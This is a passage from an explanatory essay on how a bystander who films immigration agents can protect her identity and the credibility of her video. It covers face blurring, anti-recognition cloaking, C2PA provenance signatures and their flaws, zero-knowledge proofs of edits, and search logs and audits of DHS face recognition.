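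*How important are faces for person re-identification?* (2020) treats blurring as less risky. It argues that a very strong blur removes fine detail completely, and that software that sharpens the image only produces a plausible made-up face. It also notes that Google had blurred faces in Street View since 2009 without any major incident of someone reversing the blur. The disagreement is probably mostly about how strong the blur is. A light blur leaves a lot of detail to recover, and a person editing a video at home can't easily tell how much blur is enough.

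A solid black box over the whole face is the safest choice because it leaves no facial detail to restore. An artificial face looks more natural, but *HYDRO* (2026) finds that some replacement methods leave enough of the original face for a precise match. An artificial face is also ill-suited to a video that someone may want to use as evidence.

The box has to cover the face in all 2,700 frames of Ana's video, because one missed frame may be enough to identify someone. It also leaves clothes and hair visible. Marin recounts how the authorities identified and charged Edward Crawford after a famous photograph showed him throwing a tear gas canister in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Crawford had long dreadlocks and was wearing an American flag, so people who knew him might have recognised him even with his face blacked out.

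### Getting the video out

If Ana uploads the video straight away, encryption can keep other people from watching the stored copy, as long as the storage company does not have the key. The company can then give investigators only a scrambled file and her account details. She needs to keep a copy of the key somewhere other than her phone, or losing the phone will mean losing the video.

Ana can hide her name from the public by publishing through an organisation. Feidin Santana did something similar when he gave his video of Walter Scott's death to Scott's family. A newsroom can check the original, remove the metadata, black out faces and vouch for the video without naming its source. Many newsrooms use SecureDrop, a system that lets people send files without revealing who they are. An agency may still demand her name from the newsroom. Most American states give journalists some legal protection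 for their sources, but Congress has not passed an equivalent federal law. A newsroom that never learned Ana's name can't reveal it, but it may be unable to reach her if the courier's lawyer needs a witness.

These measures don't protect Ana if an agent photographs her while she is filming, because they only change or move the file she recorded. When an agent in Maine held his phone six inches from Elinor Hilton's face, no software on her phone could have affected the picture he took.

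### Cloaking

Some researchers tried to corrupt the gallery instead. Fawkes, released in July 2020, and LowKey, released in January 2021, slightly alter photographs before people post them online. A person sees almost no difference, but face recognition software produces a misleading template. If a company copies these "cloaked" pictures into its gallery, a later search with an unaltered photograph of the same person should fail to find them. People downloaded Fawkes more than 500,000 times.

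The cloak is a small change *d* to a picture *x* that puts *g*(*x* + *d*) far from *g*(*x*), where *g* is the recognition model that turns a picture into a template. The choice of *d* therefore depends on *g*. A user has to choose *d* before posting the picture, but a company that has copied the picture can switch to a different model at any time.

*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) tested cloaking using more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. Against one older model, recognition failed 55 to 77 per cent of the time for people who had cloaked their pictures, compared with 8 per cent for people who had not. The advantage disappeared when the researchers trained the model on examples of cloaked pictures.

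A company could also wait for newer models. Fawkes failed against MagFace, a model released in March 2021. LowKey still worked against MagFace but failed against a version of CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, that the researchers had adapted to faces. Updating the cloak did not protect old pictures. The newer version of Fawkes fooled one model every time when it had altered all of a person's pictures, but the model failed only 6 per cent of the time when the older version had altered half of them.

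A single uncloaked picture, perhaps one that a friend posted, also greatly weakened the protection. Software could detect cloaked pictures almost perfectly, so a cloak might draw attention to the person using it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people would need laws to protect them from face recognition.

Newer attempts have not solved the problem that later recognition models can defeat a protection. *AuraMask* (2026) builds the protective changes into visible filters that people might like, and surveyed 630 people on whether they would accept this kind of alteration. The filters evaded recognition about as well as LowKey and better than Fawkes, but a later model had already defeated LowKey. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) criticizes the form in which studies in this field feed pictures to recognition software and the threshold they use for a match, so published success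 rates may not carry over to a real search.

American observers also face Mobile Fortify, which searches government records such as passport photographs. Nobody can cloak a photograph that the government already has. At best, cloaking might have hidden some people from Clearview AI, which copies its pictures from the internet.

### A doctored arrest photograph

Anonymity gives people less reason to trust a video. AI has made this worse by making realistic fakes easy to produce, and officials have published them too. On January 22, 2026, the White House posted an altered picture of the arrest of Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer who faced charges over a protest at a Minnesota church. The picture shows her crying. Fortune (2026) reports that the account of Kristi Noem, then the DHS secretary, had already posted the original, in which Levy Armstrong is not crying.

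The White House picture looked realistic and had no label or watermark to show it was altered, according to NOTUS's *White House Admits to Sharing a Fake Photo of Minnesota Activist*. An official responded to criticism with "The memes will continue." Levy Armstrong released her own video of the arrest the next day (Brook and Raza, *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images*, 2026).

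Technical detection was less reliable than comparing the two pictures. Google's SynthID, which looks for a hidden mark that the company's AI tools add to images, first indicated that one of those tools had been used on the picture. The Intercept (2026) found that later tests gave different results. If Noem's account had not posted the original, Levy Armstrong would have had to rely on her own video. Officials can also use the existence of fakes to dismiss a real recording, and an anonymous clip like Ana's would be easy to dismiss this way.

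### Signed pictures and the people who take them

The main technical answer is to have the camera sign each picture. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of companies, has written a standard for this, and some Leica, Nikon and Canon cameras and some Google Pixel phones use it. The device computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture. It then uses a secret key to sign the hash and details such as the time and place. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature.

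The signature shows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed the protected parts since, but not that the picture is true. *Solutions to Deepfakes* (2024) gives an example in which someone photographs a fake picture with a C2PA camera app and the new photograph passes the check. A missing signature proves little, because most genuine pictures never had one. Many social media platforms also remove the signed data, as Awan and Collomosse note in *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026). *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains that even if a platform kept the data, recompressing the picture would break the match with the hash.

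The C2PA standard also has security flaws. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) replaced the timestamp on a signed picture without the checking software detecting the change. In another case, someone got a Nikon camera to sign an AI image. Nikon cancelled the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later an Adobe tool still reported the signature as valid. Golaszewski and colleagues advise against relying on C2PA yet for journalism or legal evidence.

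A working signature may put Ana in more danger than a faulty one, because it could link her video to her. *Signing Right Away* (2025) proposes giving each device its own secret key, backed by a certificate from the manufacturer. If Ana's phone worked this way, an agency could tell that the video of the courier and a holiday picture posted under her real name came from the same phone. Manufacturers can reduce this risk by using a new key for every picture, as Google does on the Pixel 10.

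ProofMode, a free app from the privacy software group Guardian Project, is meant for witnesses and activists. It stores a hash of each photo or video with details such as the time and place, and signs these with a key on the phone. Users can leave out the location, but repeated use of one key can still link their recordings. ProofMode's checking tool failed to detect a change that Golaszewski and colleagues made to the location stored in a Pixel 10 Pro picture. The phone's signature does not cover that part of the file, so that people can remove their location for privacy, but this also let the researchers insert a false one.

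### Proving that an edited picture is genuine

Protecting someone's privacy can also make a recording harder to verify. If Ana blacks out the face of the courier's friend, the file's hash changes and the camera's signature no longer matches. Under C2PA, the editing software can sign the new version, but viewers then have to trust that software.

*VerITAS*, by Datta, Chen and Boneh, instead uses a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical way to convince people that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. Ana could prove that a genuine camera signed the original and that she changed nothing outside the black box, without revealing the face underneath.

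Greiner, Mowery and Soni (2026), in *HyperVerITAS*, made such proofs much faster by writing an edit as

published picture = *A* × original picture + *e*

Here *A* selects the pixels to keep and *e* fills in those Ana removes. The software so far handles cropping and conversion to grey, but blacking out a face has the same simple form as cropping. The table compares HyperVerITAS with TilesProof-MT and VIMz, each proving on a laptop that someone cropped a 33-megapixel picture to half its size. VerITAS ran out of memory on the same laptop with pictures larger than about 4 megapixels.

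| System | Time to make the proof | Memory | Time to check it | Size of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperVerITAS | 7 minutes | 27 GB | 1 minute | 363 MB |
| TilesProof-MT | 30 minutes | 3 GB | 5 minutes | 0.13 MB |
| VIMz | 1 hour 52 minutes | 9 GB | Half a second | 0.01 MB |

These times are tolerable for a news photograph but not for video. HyperVerITAS takes about 14 seconds to produce a proof for a 2-megapixel picture, which is roughly the size of one frame of high-definition video. At that rate, separate proofs for all 2,700 frames of Ana's recording would take nearly 11 hours and fill almost 300 gigabytes. A system designed for video might share work between frames. The fast method also needs a camera that computes a special kind of hash, so it would not work with pictures from an ordinary phone.

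*JPEGs Just Got Snipped* (Perazzo, Mattei and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter method that allows only cropping. The camera signs each small block of the picture separately, and whoever crops it combines the signatures of the remaining blocks into one short signature. Any other edit, including a blur, makes the signature check fail.

Awan and Collomosse apply zero-knowledge proofs to metadata. Their system can prove that someone took a picture within a chosen distance of a public landmark without revealing the exact coordinates. On a laptop, making the proof took 0.64 seconds and checking it 0.22 seconds. This could help a photographer in a war zone, but it would do little for Ana because her video shows the pharmacy.

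A bystander mainly needs to hide which phone made the recording, and a proof that hides the original picture does not necessarily hide the phone. HyperVerITAS checks the proof against the camera's public key, so a key that belongs to one phone could still expose her. A manufacturer could give thousands of phones the same key, but if someone stole it, people would have reason to doubt pictures from all of them. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026) proposes sending a server a hash of the picture, with optional hashes of the time, place and owner, while the manufacturer confirms that the camera is genuine. An agency might then try to get her name from the manufacturer.

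For now, Ana's most practical option is to give the original to a newsroom or lawyer she trusts and let them publish a version with the faces blacked out. They can show the original to a judge or review board in private. This relies on people keeping a secret, but it works for video and with any phone.

### Limits on the gallery and on storage

Ana cannot stop an agent from photographing her, so the remaining technical protections have to be in the system he uses to search. The simplest is a smaller gallery of photos. If agents on the street could search only pictures of people with outstanding warrants or deportation orders, their searches would not identify most observers. It would also produce fewer false matches. Agents could still ask a judge for a wider search after a serious assault, when the suspect might be a citizen with no record.

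Early deletion protects people against later searches. DHS can keep a street photograph for up to 15 years even if it matches nobody, so an agent could search it again with better software or a larger gallery. Deleting unmatched photographs within a day would mostly remove that risk, but deletion has to cover every copy. In Maine, agents had some pictures of observers on their own phones, and the record on Carly Williams allegedly affected a check at the border, far from the agent who created it.

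### What a search log could have shown

A search log records who ran each search, when and where, for what reason and with what result. To make tampering visible, the system can calculate a code for each entry from the entry itself and the code before it:

code₍ₙ₎ = hash(code₍ₙ₋₁₎, entry₍ₙ₎)

If someone changes an old entry, every later code changes too. The agency could hide the change by recalculating them all, so a court or another outside body has to receive the latest code regularly. Even then, the log records only searches made through the system, so it would miss a search that an agent asked a colleague at another agency to run.

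A log of searches could have settled much of the argument over whether agents searched for observers. In Democracy Now!'s *ICE Agents Film Minnesota Protesters & Immigrants* (2026), Nathan Freed Wessler, an ACLU lawyer, said that outsiders did not know how widely agents were using face recognition on people who film them. The programme also cited a lawsuit in which Illinois and Chicago say that DHS had used Mobile Fortify more than 100,000 times.

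In Hilton's case, a judge could have asked for records of every search by the agents at the Home Depot on the morning of January 21. If there had been none, the government would have had good evidence that the agent's threat was a bluff. ICE instead reported that it had found no entry for her in its databases. A search for her name could have missed a photograph stored without her name, but a search by time and place would have found it.

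In Williams's case, the useful log entries would be number plate lookups between about 10 a.m., when Xenia Pantos stopped to watch the agents, and 3:17 p.m., when Williams's phone rang. A log that covered only face searches would probably have shown nothing. DHS may already hold much of this information if its systems store photographs and locations as its privacy analysis allows. However, an agent could enter a false reason for a search, so a log could not establish why he ran it.

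### Approval and audit

A second person could check the reason for a search before the system shows a name. This need not be expensive, since reviewing 100,000 searches at five minutes each would occupy about four people for a year. Agents facing an immediate danger could search first and get approval afterwards. But a colleague may share the agent's view of observers. In Maine, the command centre allegedly approved the drives to observers' homes, so an approver there might have refused few searches.

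Auditors from outside the agency would be more independent. If they examine searches at random, their chance of seeing at least one improper search follows the same formula as the chance that at least one bystander films. If one search in 100 is improper, a sample of 300 gives them a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. If only ten of 100,000 searches are improper, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. Random checks are therefore good at finding a common practice but likely to miss a single agent with a grudge. To find such an agent, auditors could start with complaints or examine every search that was made near a protest and did not lead to an arrest. They would also need video of the encounter, because they could learn little from a log that gives only "officer safety" as the reason for a search.

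An agency that runs all these controls itself can also weaken them by expanding the gallery, extending the storage period or accepting filming as a reason to search. The law enforcement exception in DHS's policy on protected speech could already allow agents to treat filming as obstruction.

Congress could make the controls harder to undo by giving an independent body its own copy of the log and the power to order deletions. It could also require agencies to tell people about searches that identified them, after a delay if an investigation is under way. Similarly, under American wiretap law, people named in a wiretap order already normally receive notice within 90 days of its end. With such a notice, Ana would know that an agent had looked her up, and she could ask a court to find out why.
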